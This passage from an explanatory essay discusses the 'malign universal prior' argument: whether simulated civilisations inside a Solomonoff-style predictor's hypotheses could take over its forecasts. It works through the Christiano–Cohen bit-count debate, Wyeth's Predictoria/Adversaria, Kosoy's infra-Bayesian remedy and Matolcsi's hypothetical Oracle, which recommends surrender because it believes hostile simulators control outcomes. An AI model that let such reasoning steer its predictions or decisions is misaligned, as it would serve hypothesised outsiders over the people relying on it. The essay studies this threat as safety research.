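On the same assumption, a deviation would also be suicidal, because the first wrong bit would end the simulation. Cohen expects far more support among the agents for keeping the simulation going than for ending it to get a single chance to mislead somebody.

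Christiano instead describes a forecaster who reasons about the universal prior without running all the machines, which nobody could do. The agents try to affect what that reasoning concludes. They aim at output rules that haven't started writing yet, not at machines that have long been copying the data. The intended model likewise writes nothing until somebody builds the camera. If Christiano is right, the agents lose both the clue from survival and the motive for leaving things alone, but they are still ignorant about the output rule.

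### What a wrong guess does

The symmetry protects the forecaster much less than it appears to. Suppose the camera has recorded 0110 and the agents want the forecaster to predict a 1 next. In an example based on one of Christiano's, they send out a series of very energetic photons, using frequency A for 1 and frequency B for 0. They don't know how their machine's output rule converts the two frequencies to bits, or whether it uses them at all.

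| How the output rule treats the photons | What the machine writes | Effect on the forecast after 0110 |
|---|---|---|
| A as 1, B as 0 | 01101 | Favours a 1 |
| A as 0, B as 1 | 10010 | None, because the first bit is wrong |
| Ignores them | Something else | Almost always none, for a long enough record |

If the agents guess wrong about the frequencies, the machine's output differs from the camera's data at the first bit, so conditioning removes the machine. A wrong guess never produces 01100, the string that would push the forecast the other way. Before any data arrive, the agents have raised the probabilities of 01101 and 10010 equally, as the symmetry requires. After the forecaster conditions on 0110, only the increase for 01101 remains.

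Cohen had asked whether all actions would be equally good for agents who cared only about the next bit their machine writes. Christiano agreed that agents can't change the overall share of sequences that start with 1, but replied that these agents have worked out the camera's record and care about what follows that particular record. Cohen later conceded that if the inhabitants write a 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world, the string becomes more likely to appear in the output, because the output is probably simple to describe given the world. But Cohen still thought this gave them only slight and imprecise control.

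Because of the twin machine that flips every bit, half of the weight the agents might have had goes to machines that write the opposite of what they intended, which is a loss of one bit. The intended model also loses one bit, because for every rule that copies the camera there is an equally long one that writes its negative, so the loss cancels when we compare the agents with the intended model.

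### How likely is a rule that reads a camera?

Much of the argument about the 127 bits is similar. Christiano accepts that any particular guess about the output rule is almost certainly wrong, but points out that none of the 3^80 rules reads a camera either. Reading a hard drive in the Game of Life, for example, takes many more states. We therefore have to consider all the ways of adding states to the same physics, and compare the total weight of those that read the camera with the total weight of those that read something the agents control.

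In Christiano's example, which uses made-up numbers, a fraction 2^(−1000) of all the extended output rules read one particular camera, and a fraction 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events in the history of the universe. A civilisation that can stage those events controls a channel with 2^400 times as much weight as the camera. Its chance of affecting any given machine's output is still negligible. But when the forecaster conditions on the data, the machines that write something unrelated to the agents' signal drop out, so only the relative weights of the remaining machines matter.

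The agents also don't have to settle on one guess. If a thousand different output rules each have a share of 2^(−100), and the agents can make all of them produce the desired string, their combined share is about 2^(−90). Back in the Game of Life, agents who have worked out that they live on such a grid could:

- copy the string into an enormous number of places, so that many rules that pick a place find it;
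- make a single cell spell out the string over successive ticks of the clock;
- use the region where the first live cells were, because a rule can refer to it more easily than to a distant region;
- write the string in many different codes at once.

The agents might need extremely complex engineering to make a single cell behave like this, but the engineering, like their plans, adds nothing to the length of the program that simulates them.

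Christiano challenges anyone to describe a plausible rule that reads the camera and has no simpler counterpart that reads something the agents control. He admits that two things count against the agents. The camera comes earlier in history, and the agents' world contains far more of interest by the time they act, so a rule such as "find a conspicuous structure and read it" has more structures to choose from. Christiano expects both effects to be tiny but doesn't calculate them.

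This answers the objection from ignorance, provided the intended model is the only competitor. Agents who know only which kinds of rule are short still have an advantage over camera builders who ignored the question. Cohen's better objection concerns a competitor that doesn't need a camera pointer of the ordinary length.

### A rival program without agents

The agents get much of their weight from the importance update, since they copy only data that feed important decisions. Cohen points out that a program could make the same selection itself:

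1. Draw a machine at random, using the same prior the forecaster uses.
2. Run it and look for someone who uses that prior to make an important decision.
3. If there is such a person, output the data they are predicting. If not, draw another machine.

This program gets the same saving as the agents and keeps copying the data, because it contains no agents who want to do otherwise. If it has much more weight than the agents, the forecast stays accurate even if the intended model has almost no weight.

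It also simplifies the comparison. Agents who spread their effort over many important decisions give each one only a small share, and the rival spreads its weight in the same way. Both need the same number of bits to single out this particular camera, so Cohen cancels those bits and compares the lengths of two descriptions, one of agents who end up writing important data and the other of a procedure that finds important data directly.

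Christiano had already considered such a competitor and thought it would be too long. A program that refers to the universal prior has to contain an interpreter for the language it is written in, and in Christiano's view even a simple interpreter is much longer than the shortest programs that compute a rich universe. Cohen replies that the agents face the same overhead. Advanced agents can arise only in worlds whose laws support general computation, so worlds where a simple computation arises on its own should be at least as common as worlds where life does. If a world can build the interpreter, the selection procedure can benefit from it as easily as the agents can.

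That reply is weaker than it looks, because an interpreter doesn't usually assemble itself and then start running the selection procedure, whereas living things that build computers may go on to use them for their own purposes. Cohen needs either a world where the right computation appears without anyone wanting it, or code that sets it up. Neither participant gives an example of such a world or writes out the code.

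### Ninety-six bits against thirty

Cohen eventually gave numerical estimates for the steps. The ranges in the table are 50% intervals for what Cohen's estimate would be after another hour of thought. The final column includes a change Cohen made later in the discussion.

| What has to happen | Bits | Range | Bits after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents arise | 18 | 10–50 | 18 |
| The machine has not yet written anything | 18 | 10–30 | 18 |
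| They guess well about an output they can control | 40 | 18–150 | 25 |
| They decide to write important data from other worlds | 15 | 8–35 | 15 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 | 5 |
| Total for the agents | 96 | | 81 |
| Rival program that selects important data | 30 | 18–100 | 30 |

On the first set of estimates, the agents are 66 bits behind. The odds in favour of the rival are therefore 2^66 to 1, or about 7 × 10^19 to 1, and a forecaster could ignore the agents completely. The revision narrows the gap to 51 bits, but the odds are still about 2 × 10^15 to 1.

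The ranges are so wide that these odds mean little by themselves. If every step for the agents were at the bottom of its range and the rival were at the top of its own, the agents would need 47 bits and the rival 100, so the agents would win by 53 bits. But Cohen said the ranges are fairly correlated, so a low figure in one row tends to go with low figures in the others. If every row is at the bottom of its first range, the rival is ahead by 29 bits, and if every row is at the top, by 177.

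Christiano gave the agents far more weight than Cohen did. His 2016 post suggested that, among programs that do anything interesting, worlds whose agents try to copy important data might have a share of more than one in a million or one in a billion. That corresponds to at most 20 or 30 bits, while Cohen's first four rows, which describe roughly the same thing, add up to 91.

The two rows about what the agents decide to do total 20 bits, so only about one civilisation in a million both tries to influence the prior and deviates. Christiano found this surprisingly low but not indefensible, and saw no reason to count the decisions separately, since a civilisation that wanted to influence forecasters would presumably do both. Cohen had split them to allow for civilisations that write accurate data because they think their survival depends on it. The 5 bits in the second row mean that 31 civilisations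 copy faithfully for every one that deviates.

### Searching for signals instead of decisions

Christiano's main objection is that the table's comparison is unfair. The rival program searches through many possible worlds until it finds its target, but the agents' side of the table starts with one particular kind of world and adds a separate penalty for each further requirement: that life arises there, that the machine stays silent in the meantime, and that the agents guess the channel.

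A fairer comparison would be with a program that also searches. It could search many worlds for a pattern that agents can produce, such as the most common string or the one that appears in the highest-energy experiments, and output what it finds. The program needn't mention agents. Civilisations in many worlds would supply the patterns by trying to write to such a program. This search replaces the first three rows of the table. It might also replace most of the fourth if the pattern rarely appears unless someone makes it deliberately.

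Christiano then compares a search for a conspicuous pattern with a search for an important decision made with a universal prior. He considers it extremely likely that the first is simpler, because whatever method a program uses to recognise importance, there should be some cruder test that agents could arrange to pass.

Cohen agreed that the new search would be a good deal shorter than the first three rows combined. But besides finding a signal, the program would need a rule for turning a physical pattern into a string of bits, and if it found several signals, it would have to combine them or choose between them. Both searches also have to recognise rather similar things, because the worlds with important decisions are likely to be the worlds with agents. Cohen's very preliminary guess was that the two searches are within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

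That guess removes most of the gap in the table. We can keep 30 bits for the rival, let the search for a signal be up to 15 bits shorter or longer, and assume that Christiano is right about the fourth row, which leaves only the 5 bits for deviating to add.

| Search for a signal | Agents' total | Rival | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits shorter than the rival | 20 | 30 | About 1,000 to 1 for the agents |
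| Equally long | 35 | 30 | 32 to 1 for the rival |
| 15 bits longer than the rival | 50 | 30 | About a million to 1 for the rival |

If the fourth row still adds its full 15 bits, the rival has the advantage in all three cases, though only by 5 bits in the first. The original odds of 10^19 to 1 depended heavily on counting the bits for each of the agents' steps separately.

### Acting with a small probability

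Agents may care about many other things, and trying to control the prior could take a lot of resources. Christiano suggests that they can use fewer by acting only some of the time. If they try with a probability of 1%, their average resource use falls by a factor of 100, while the programs in which they act lose only about 7 bits.

Cohen compares this to buying shoes. Someone who won't pay $100 for a pair could buy them with a probability of 1% and spend only $1 on average, but they would also get shoes only 1% of the time, so randomizing doesn't make the shoes better value. More generally, tossing a coin to choose between two policies shouldn't produce more value than the better of the two.

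Christiano answers that the agents' influence over the forecast doesn't shrink in proportion to their weight. If we ignore all other programs and agents who always act have 1,000 times the weight of the intended model, they control 99.9% of the forecast. If they act half the time, the ratio drops to 500 to 1 and they still control 99.8%. If they act 1% of the time, the ratio is 10 to 1 and they control 91%.

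Acting with a small probability can beat both never acting and always acting. Suppose full control of the forecast is worth 1 unit to the agents and an attempt uses resources worth 2 units. Never acting is worth 0, and always acting is worth 0.999 − 2, or about −1. Acting with a probability of 1% is worth 0.91 − 0.02 = 0.89.

Cohen's rule about coin tosses holds when the payoff depends on what the agents actually do on a given occasion, but here it depends on the probability that they act. The random bits that decide whether a civilisation acts are part of the input to its machine, so a policy of acting 1% of the time means the civilisation acts in programs with 1% of the total weight. The forecaster's prediction combines all of these programs. The civilisations in the other 99% therefore give up nothing and get the same result, provided they care about what happens in the forecaster's world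 and not just about having caused it.

This also requires the forecaster's beliefs about the prior to depend on the agents' actual policy. A forecaster who reasons about the prior without computing it would have to predict how such civilisations behave, perhaps by simulating their early history and checking whether they commit to such a policy. If the forecaster's conclusions don't depend on what the agents choose, the agents have no reason to act even 1% of the time.

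The saving is also available only to agents who have more weight than they need. If the agents start with a thousandth of the weight of their main competitor, always acting gives them about 0.1% of the forecast, and acting 1% of the time gives them about 0.001%. In that range the influence does shrink in proportion, and Cohen's comparison with the shoes is right. But if the agents' program is X bits shorter than its competitor, Christiano argues, anyone who thinks the agents won't interfere has to explain why they wouldn't do it even in a fraction 2^(−X) of their worlds. Competition from other agents could also use up this extra weight.

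Cohen also objects to how Christiano uses small probabilities. If something makes up 1% of what a civilisation values, it doesn't follow that the civilisation has a 1% chance of acting as if it valued nothing else. A rational agent that values two things makes trade-offs between them. Similarly, a rational agent that is unsure about the output rule doesn't pick one at random and then act as if it were certain. Given a choice between a sure reward of 0.9 and an even chance of 0 or 1, it takes the sure reward every time. Cohen suspects that if each step of the story uses a few bits to override sensible behaviour, the agents' goals end up explaining very little of what they do. The example with 1 and 2 units shows that agents with a large surplus can deliberately choose to act at random, but the example doesn't help with agents whose surplus depends on earlier irrational choices.

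### Where the two still differ

Cohen and Christiano end up agreeing that the answer depends on how much weight the agents have relative to the rival program. The agents can't observe their machine's output rule, but they don't need to if their signals reach enough of the short rules. They can also choose their targets in the same proportions as the rival does. The camera therefore makes almost no difference to the comparison. Christiano's statement was that agents with much more weight than the rival control nearly every important forecast made with that prior, while agents with much less might take over a tiny fraction of the forecasts, and Cohen accepted this as about right.

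Christiano and Cohen disagree about the difference in bits between the shortest program that finds a signal agents could have made and the shortest program that finds an important prediction. Christiano expects the signal to take far fewer bits, while Cohen thinks the two lengths are close and adds a few bits for the agents' decision to deviate. Someone could count the difference by writing both programs for the same machine, but the result would depend on the machine.

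## Whether it is a mistake to expect interference from simulators

A forecaster who gives 99% of the weight to programs that contain simulators expects the data to come from a simulation. That expectation might be correct, in which case it is reasonable to forecast interference. Christiano and Cohen both treat a large weight for simulated agents as a fault in the prior.

Cole Wyeth, who works with Hutter on the theory of AIXI, recalls in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that he used to defend the prior on the grounds that sound credences should track reality and so couldn't be open to attack. If the prior gives good reasons to think we are in a simulation whose owners will tamper with it, he argued, we should take that possibility seriously too. He partly changed his mind in April 2025, after talking with several researchers at a conference.

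His reason was that the prior's bridge rules, which connect a simulated world to the data, don't favour data that reach a predictor, although every predictor knows that its own data do. If the data come from a sensor attached to a computer, the intended model needs extra bits to encode this as a coincidence. Simulators would explain it, because they only bother to copy data that reach a decision maker.

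In the earlier camera example, the agents needed 70 bits instead of 370 to locate the camera's data, because they considered only data that feed important decisions. This gave them a 162-bit lead over the intended model. But the forecaster also knows that the data feed an important decision. If the prior were conditioned on this, the intended model would also need only 70 bits to locate the data, and it would lead by 138 bits. With these invented numbers, the forecaster believes in simulators only because the prior leaves out something the forecaster knows, so the belief is a mistake by the forecaster's own standards.

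AIXI, which is modeled as separate from its environment, has a similar gap. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to turn the usual criticisms of this into theorems, mainly for a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

### Predictoria and Adversaria

Wyeth calls the forecaster's world Predictoria and the simulators' world Adversaria. The simulators simulate Predictoria from the viewpoint of important decision makers and alter the simulation just after each decision. If people in Predictoria think they may be in such a simulation, they have a reason to choose whatever the simulators would reward.

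Wyeth at first replied that a simulation can only make a program longer, since our physics already explains what we see. Dai answered with a case in which simulation adds almost nothing to the length. Two deterministic worlds, Predictoria and Adversaria, have the same laws, P, but different initial conditions. Adversaria has colonised its universe and runs a trillion physical reconstructions of Predictoria, which contain hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events.

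| Part of the program | Original Predictoria | One reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | P | P |
| Initial conditions | Predictoria's | Adversaria's |
| Pointer | To the planet | To the reconstruction |

Adversaria's technology and plans don't appear in the table because they develop from its initial conditions, just as the planet's history does in the original. If the last two rows take about the same number of bits in each column, every reconstruction has about the same weight as the original. The original then has about one trillionth of the total weight.

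Dai adds that civilisations at Predictoria's stage must be fairly likely to go on to run such simulations. If only one in a thousand does, the simulations' weight falls by a factor of a thousand, but their number could more than make up for it.

The factor of a trillion may not hold, because it depends on how the program points to a reconstruction. If pointers are coordinates of equal length, a trillion reconstructions get a trillion times the weight of one. But suppose the program searches Adversaria for reconstructions of Predictoria and then picks one of those it finds. Picking one out of a trillion takes 40 bits, so each gets about a trillionth of the weight a single reconstruction would have had, and the total stays the same. In the discussion of the post, Wyeth also denies that a trillion simulations increase the weight by a factor of a trillion. Carlsmith's coin-toss example raised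 the same difficulty, that the number of copies matters under some pointers and not under others.

If Dai is right, people in Predictoria should constantly expect departures from their physics. Different simulators might interfere in different ways, but Dai thinks people would have a strong motive to work out which departures are most likely instead of assuming that they cancel out.

### Why interventions must become rare

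Nobody has seen such a departure so far, and each day without one seems to count against the simulations. Dai thinks simulators could avoid this by stopping the altered simulation some time after an intervention and using its resources to start a new one from an unaltered copy of Predictoria. There would then always be plenty of simulations that match everything observed so far.

Wyeth's reply is a counting argument. A program in which the simulators intervene at a particular moment has to determine that moment. We can combine all these programs into a single hypothesis, in which the physics is fixed and the moment of intervention is random. Moments with short descriptions get most of the probability, and there can't be many of them. Fewer than 2^21 descriptions (about two million) are 20 bits or shorter. If the forecaster observes once a second for 32 years, at most about 0.2% of its observations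 come at moments that 20 bits can single out. Over 32,000 years, the share is at most about 0.0002%. Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that it isn't in the kind of simulation where someone intervenes.

Simulators can't keep interference likely forever by restarting the simulations. A first intervention on Tuesday and a first intervention on Wednesday are different continuations of the data, so the probabilities for all possible days add up to at most 1. The weight of the original world's program never changes, because the program makes no errors. If that weight is 2^(−600), the probability of a first intervention can match it at no more than 2^600 different moments.

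But 2^600 is about 4 × 10^180, so this guarantee is useless in practice. Wyeth accepts that the counting argument doesn't defeat the malign prior argument. Description length grows very slowly as moments get later, and fear of Adversaria could affect decisions for many years, especially at important moments. An important moment is also likely to have a short description, such as "the first time anyone uses the prior to choose a government", even if its date takes longer to describe.

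### What the two worlds would have to be like

Wyeth ends up thinking that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but demands a great deal of Adversaria:

- Its laws and initial conditions have to be simple.
- Intelligent life has to evolve there. If the program had to contain a description of intelligence, it could use that description to find the predictor in Predictoria directly, and Adversaria would be unnecessary.
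- Life probably has to evolve fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. Wyeth credits this point to the researcher Abram Demski.
- The inhabitants have to care a lot about influencing worlds they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects may be a philosophical mistake.
- They need enough computing power to run the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with simulators in other worlds. This could be hard, since none of them can compute the universal prior and they may struggle to reason about each other.

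The third demand is weaker than the others because, as Xu pointed out, some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Agents with a long future could plan around a time given by such a number.

Predictoria also has to meet two conditions. It must be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria would need far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must also be able to reason about Adversaria, although a world complex enough to produce an advanced civilisation is hard to predict. If they can't tell what the simulators want, believing they are in a simulation gives them no reason to act differently.

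A commenter went further and argued that the simulation hypothesis predicts everything, so we can't learn anything about the simulators' values from it. Wyeth replied that if there were only one world like Adversaria, the universal prior would predict its simulators' values, though they might be hard to work out in practice. Even if there were many such worlds and their simulators failed to coordinate, the simulators' values could have enough in common to push forecasts in one direction.

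Wyeth compares the malign prior argument to an argument for God. You might think it unlikely that you would be a thinking being rather than a rock, and conclude that a thinking creator took an interest in you. Most people who accept evolution don't find this persuasive, because only thinking beings can ask the question. The argument is stronger under the universal prior, which does treat being a thinking observer as unlikely. Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

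### Kosoy's three conditions

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* blames the programs that contain agents with preferences. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI agents, thinks the problem is more general and needs only three things:

1. The predictor prefers simple hypotheses.
2. Its hypotheses are about its own inputs, not about the world as a whole. Kosoy calls such a predictor Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of the mind from the physical world.
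3. It can reason well enough to estimate what civilisations in other worlds would do.

Any capable predictor needs the first. Relying on the absence of the third is risky, because the protection disappears once the predictor becomes capable enough. Kosoy therefore wants to remove the second.

She explained why to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The ordinary hypothesis needs a complicated bridge rule to pick out this particular computer and its camera's pixels, while simulators can store their copy of the data in something much easier to describe, such as their world's equivalent of electron spins. If this saves 100 bits, the simulation hypothesis gets about 10^30 times as much prior weight, and the predictor becomes practically certain of it.

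This certainty depends on the observer. In one of Kosoy's examples, a being with great powers of reasoning wakes up in a world whose wizards have summoned it to save them. It finds that the existence of simulators would explain very well why it is the summoned being and not someone else. A milkmaid in the same world has much less reason to believe in the simulators, since they would have no motive to copy what she sees. The two could therefore disagree about the simulators even after sharing all their evidence about the world.

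Some beliefs in simulators would avoid this mistake. Suppose physicists could work out which worlds simulators like to simulate, and this explained the exact value of a constant of nature that nothing else could explain. Kosoy thinks it would then be rational to reason about the simulators. The milkmaid would have the same reason to believe in them as the summoned being, because the evidence concerns the laws of physics, which are the same for both.

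Cartesian hypotheses cause trouble even without simulators. Suppose someone throws a towel over a predictor's camera and every pixel goes black. The predictor might consider the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. This hypothesis is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, because "all pixels are black" is a very short condition when written in terms of the predictor's inputs. A physicist would dismiss it immediately, because a law of nature that mentioned a covered camera would be extremely contrived.

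### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel propose a remedy, infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses describe the world from no one's point of view. The agent then has to locate itself in that world.

The first half of the name refers to a way of handling hypotheses that leave something unspecified. Suppose the even-numbered bits of a sequence follow a simple rule, but the odd-numbered bits come from a source that matches none of the predictor's hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian may then fail to learn the rule for the even bits, because errors on the odd bits distort the weights of the hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the even bits and say nothing about the odd ones, because it is a set of probability distributions, one for every way the odd bits might behave. The agent finds each action's worst expected result across the set, then chooses the action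 whose worst result is best.

In the physicalist version, each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the world and the results of computations. The two are connected, since the number on a calculator's screen depends on the answer to the sum. The agent uses this connection to find itself:

1. Take a program and consider what the world would look like if the program gave one output, and what it would look like if it gave another.
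2. If the two worlds differ physically, the world runs that program. If they look the same, there is no reason to think it does.
3. Apply the test to the agent's own source code, with a particular series of observations as input.

For example, the agent may want to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers its own program with a red room as input, and imagines that the program outputs "raise the left hand" or "raise the right hand". If the physical world that the hypothesis describes depends on which output the program gives, then somewhere in that world the agent is seeing a red room and acting on it.

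The hypothesis therefore doesn't need a bridge rule, and simulators gain nothing by offering an easier one. A trillion simulations also count no more than one, because the test only determines whether the world runs the program with a given input. Kosoy argues that counting copies makes little sense in any case. Two servers in separate rooms may look like two copies, but it is unclear how many copies there are if one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

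A critic objected that removing bridge rules takes away only one of the simulators' advantages, because they can still concentrate on important decisions. Kosoy replied that without bridge rules, only the laws of physics are left to explain, and simulators don't explain them any better than the ordinary hypothesis does. The balance sheet supports her, since all the agents' advantage there came from locating the camera's data, but it doesn't prove that no other advantage remains. Any remaining advantage matters for a common safeguard, which is to have a predictor refuse to answer when its leading hypotheses disagree. If the predictor ignores hypotheses with less than a billionth of the weight, the safeguard works only when the intended model is within about 30 bits of the simulators' programs.

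In the interview, Kosoy conjectured that physicalist agents in the same world would come to agree, because none of them gives special status to its own viewpoint. Their agreement would rule out cases like the summoned being and the milkmaid. She had not proved the conjecture. The original article also contained no bounds on the agents' losses, though Kosoy thought its ideas were enough to prove some simple ones.

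The theory also has the strange consequence that an agent can never be certain a program isn't running, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal that it is. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it can't usefully want a program not to run. For example, it could value a world that runs the program of a happy person, but it couldn't wish for a world that doesn't run the program of someone in agony. Kosoy calls this the most controversial part of the framework and says she doesn't yet understand it well. The problem seems serious for an account of how an agent should act, even if the theory gives sensible predictions.

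Some agents that start out Cartesian might also discover physicalism as one of their hypotheses. AIXI can't do this, because the hypothesis would have to contain AIXI's source code, and AIXI isn't computable. An agent with access to a computer that can run short versions of its code might be able to.

### The same argument without the universal prior

David Matolcsi thinks the universal prior makes the problem look more exotic than it is. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he imagines that people have built an Oracle, an AI that honestly predicts what will be observed after each possible decision. When an alien civilisation demands territory, the people ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight, and how likely if they give in.

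By any normal calculation, the people would win a war, and the President would be pleased. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at an important moment takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for each real one. Some civilisations would run such simulations to influence real Oracles that reason in this way. The Oracle estimates that the aliens' values are more common among these civilisations than human values. It concludes that the simulators will show it a satisfied President if it recommends giving in and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war, so it predicts that giving in will turn out better.

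As the aliens take over a border planet, a farmer protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but it thinks the simulators probably produced only the one sentence it heard. Like the milkmaid, the farmer has evidence that the Oracle can't share.

Matolcsi considers this difference in viewpoint a smaller problem than asking the Oracle for probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 999 simulated Oracles for each real one. In the real world, the President would approve of war with 90% probability and of giving in with 20% probability. In the simulations, the President always approves of giving in and never of war.

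| | War | Giving in |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of approval in the real world | 90% | 20% |
| Probability of approval in a simulation | 0% | 100% |
| The Oracle's forecast | 0.09% | 99.92% |
| Value, if approval is worth 1,000,000 in the real world and 1 in each simulation | 900,000 | 200,999 |

The forecast is correct for an Oracle that could be any of the thousand. But a territorial decision in the real world affects whole planets, while the same decision in a simulation that uses little compute affects almost nothing. Once we weight each case by its importance, war is clearly better. Matolcsi also applies this to everyday choices. Someone can think they are probably in a short simulation and still act as if they weren't, because their actions matter much more if they aren't.

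The universal prior matters to the argument only if the universe is infinite, because there are then infinitely many real and simulated Oracles to compare. The prior weights them by how easy they are to describe, as in UDASSA. Simulators in a simple world could then gain influence by running one simulation in a place with a short description instead of running millions. Matolcsi concludes that questions such as whether life can arise in very small Turing machines do not matter, because the argument would still work with simulators in a universe like ours who run more simulations.

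One critical comment asks how the Oracle could know what the simulators want. Matolcsi answers that all of them would like us to hand power to an AI that works out the simulators' various values and serves them. Another critic says that an Oracle is defective if its forecasts hold only in simulations. Matolcsi accepts that training probably wouldn't produce such an Oracle but sees no error in its reasoning, since most Oracles in its position really are simulated.

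Wyeth commented that the generalisation was correct and showed how little of the original argument depended on reliable calculations. That seems a fair criticism of both versions. But they need different evidence, because Matolcsi's argument requires many simulations to exist, while the argument from the universal prior requires only short programs, whether or not anyone runs them. The story also gives a second answer to Wyeth's original view. Even if a belief in simulators is entirely sound, a forecast based on it can be a bad guide to how we should act.

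### Why would simulators act for someone who only reasons about them?

Matolcsi's simulators cause the Oracle's observations. Agents inside a program of the universal prior have no causal connection to Christiano's forecaster, who only reasons about what the programs would output. They need a reason to think that their choices affect the forecaster's conclusions.

Suppose influence over the forecaster is worth 100 units to the agents, and writing the data uses resources worth 2 units. If they write it, the forecaster has a 60% chance of concluding that they write it. If they don't, it has a 57% chance of wrongly concluding the same. The difference of 3 percentage points is worth 3 units, more than the 2 units that writing the data uses. Whether the agents should count this difference depends on their decision theory.

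Under causal decision theory, the agents have no reason to spend the 2 units, because nothing they do can physically affect a forecaster who isn't running their program. Evidential decision theory gives them a reason, because writing the data is evidence that the forecaster expects it. Logical decision theory, a family of proposals that includes functional decision theory, also gives them a reason. It treats a choice as the output of a computation, and the agents consider what would follow, everywhere that computation matters, if the output were different. Since the forecaster is reasoning about the same computation, the agents can treat the forecaster's conclusion as depending on their choice.

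| Decision theory | If the forecaster runs their program | If the forecaster only reasons about it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | They may have a reason to write the data | They have none |
| Evidential or logical | They may have a reason to write the data | They have one if the reasoning follows their choice closely enough |

An agent that follows causal decision theory and can't tell whether someone is running it may act on the chance that someone is, but one that is sure nobody runs the full set of programs has no such reason to act. Wyeth's requirement that Adversaria's inhabitants care about distant worlds is therefore too weak. They must also accept a decision theory under which that concern gives them a reason to act.

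Even with such a theory, the agents need the forecaster's reasoning to depend on what they choose. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* asked whether an abstract reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would output. If the forecaster can only make a general guess about civilisations, the 60% and 57% in the example might both be 58%, and the agents would gain nothing. General reasoning can still provide some connection between the forecast and the agents' choice, because a forecaster who understands why civilisations of a certain kind would try to influence the prior may be using the same argument that persuades them to do it. The malign prior argument works only if this connection is strong enough to justify the agents' effort, and its strength is unknown.

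### Can the forecaster refuse?

The forecaster's decision theory matters too. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one participant points out that causal decision theory doesn't protect a forecaster from simulators. An agent that believes 99.9% of its copies are in simulations will do what the simulators want if they offer a large enough reward, because in a simulation its action causes the reward. Wyeth replies that a broken promise is evidence against the simulation, but that a threat can stay credible longer. An agent that always obeys never finds out whether anyone would have carried out the threat.

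Suppose each simulation punishes disobedience with a loss of 10 units, while obeying loses the agent 1,000 units in the original world and nothing in a simulation. The causal agent takes the 99.9% probability that it is in a simulation as given, so its expected loss is 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 units from disobeying and 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit from obeying. It therefore obeys.

A logical decision theorist would ask what happens if agents like it always disobey the simulators. Simulators who can predict this have no reason to build the simulations, so the agent loses nothing by disobeying and 1,000 units by obeying. As another participant in the discussion put it, the agent's probability of being in a hostile simulation is high if the agent would give in to it and zero if the agent would ignore it.

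This defence works only against simulators who predict the agent's policy correctly and abandon a threat that won't benefit them. If they would run 999 simulations and punish disobedience regardless, disobeying would lose 9,990 units over all the copies, and the agent would do better to obey. The defence also works only for a forecaster that can choose whether to obey. Matolcsi's Oracle reports the observations it predicts and has no policy it could use to refuse, so the people who read its forecasts would have to refuse instead.

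The main objection in the discussion was that an agent can't simply decide to ignore its beliefs. Any decision theory needs a model of the situation, and the model comes from the prior. An agent that believes a hostile hypothesis just expects most of its options to end in disaster, which doesn't feel like an attack. To conclude that it was being manipulated through its beliefs, the agent would need another belief, which would come from the same prior.

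The objection holds for an agent that first forms its beliefs and then chooses the best action. It doesn't apply to an agent that compares whole policies before conditioning on its data, as in Dai's updateless decision theory, because the comparison then includes how the simulators would respond to each policy. But such an agent still needs the prior to predict those responses. Logical decision theory has no agreed mathematical form, so nobody can yet calculate how much weight the hostile programs would lose if the forecaster refused.

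## What carries over to predictors that can be computed

The universal prior isn't computable, so nobody can run it to see whether simulated agents control it. Actual forecasts have to come from a weaker method, and the theorems and the malign prior argument may not apply to it.

### Limits on length and time

The obvious substitute for M(x) adds up the same weights, but only for programs of at most L bits that write x within T steps. The total rises towards M(x) as both limits grow. With fixed limits, though, it fails on records longer than T bits, because no program can write that many bits in T steps.

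A more useful version limits the time for each forecast. Every program of up to L bits acts as a predictor, which may keep notes between forecasts and must return a probability for the next bit within T steps. If it doesn't answer in time, we count its answer as one half. Each program gets a weight proportional to 2^(−length), and the forecast is the weighted average of their answers. A computer can calculate this by running every program. With L = 40 there are about two trillion programs, so each forecast takes about two trillion times T steps.

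Sterkenburg states the regret bound and the convergence theorem for any countable collection of hypotheses, so both apply here. If a 30-bit program in the pool predicts a sequence perfectly, the bounded predictor gives the actual bit a probability below one half at most 30 times. No probability is lost, because every program always gives an answer.

The bounded predictor can learn fewer sequences than Solomonoff induction can. Putnam's construction produces a sequence that the bounded predictor never learns. The program for that sequence may well be shorter than 40 bits, because it needs only the predictor's rule, the two limits and a few more instructions. But the program has to run two trillion others to write each bit, so it exceeds the time limit. If we raise T enough to admit it, the same construction gives a new sequence that takes longer to compute.

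### The speed prior

A fixed limit treats a program that takes T steps very differently from one that takes T + 1. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed a gradual penalty, partly because the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. One simple version of a speed prior is

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x) over all minimal programs p for x

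Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to write x. Doubling the running time reduces a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length.

We can find a loss bound in the same way as before. A single program contributes 2^(−ℓ)/t to the sum, so the total log loss on the sequence it writes is at most ℓ + log₂ t. For a program of 100 bits, this gives:

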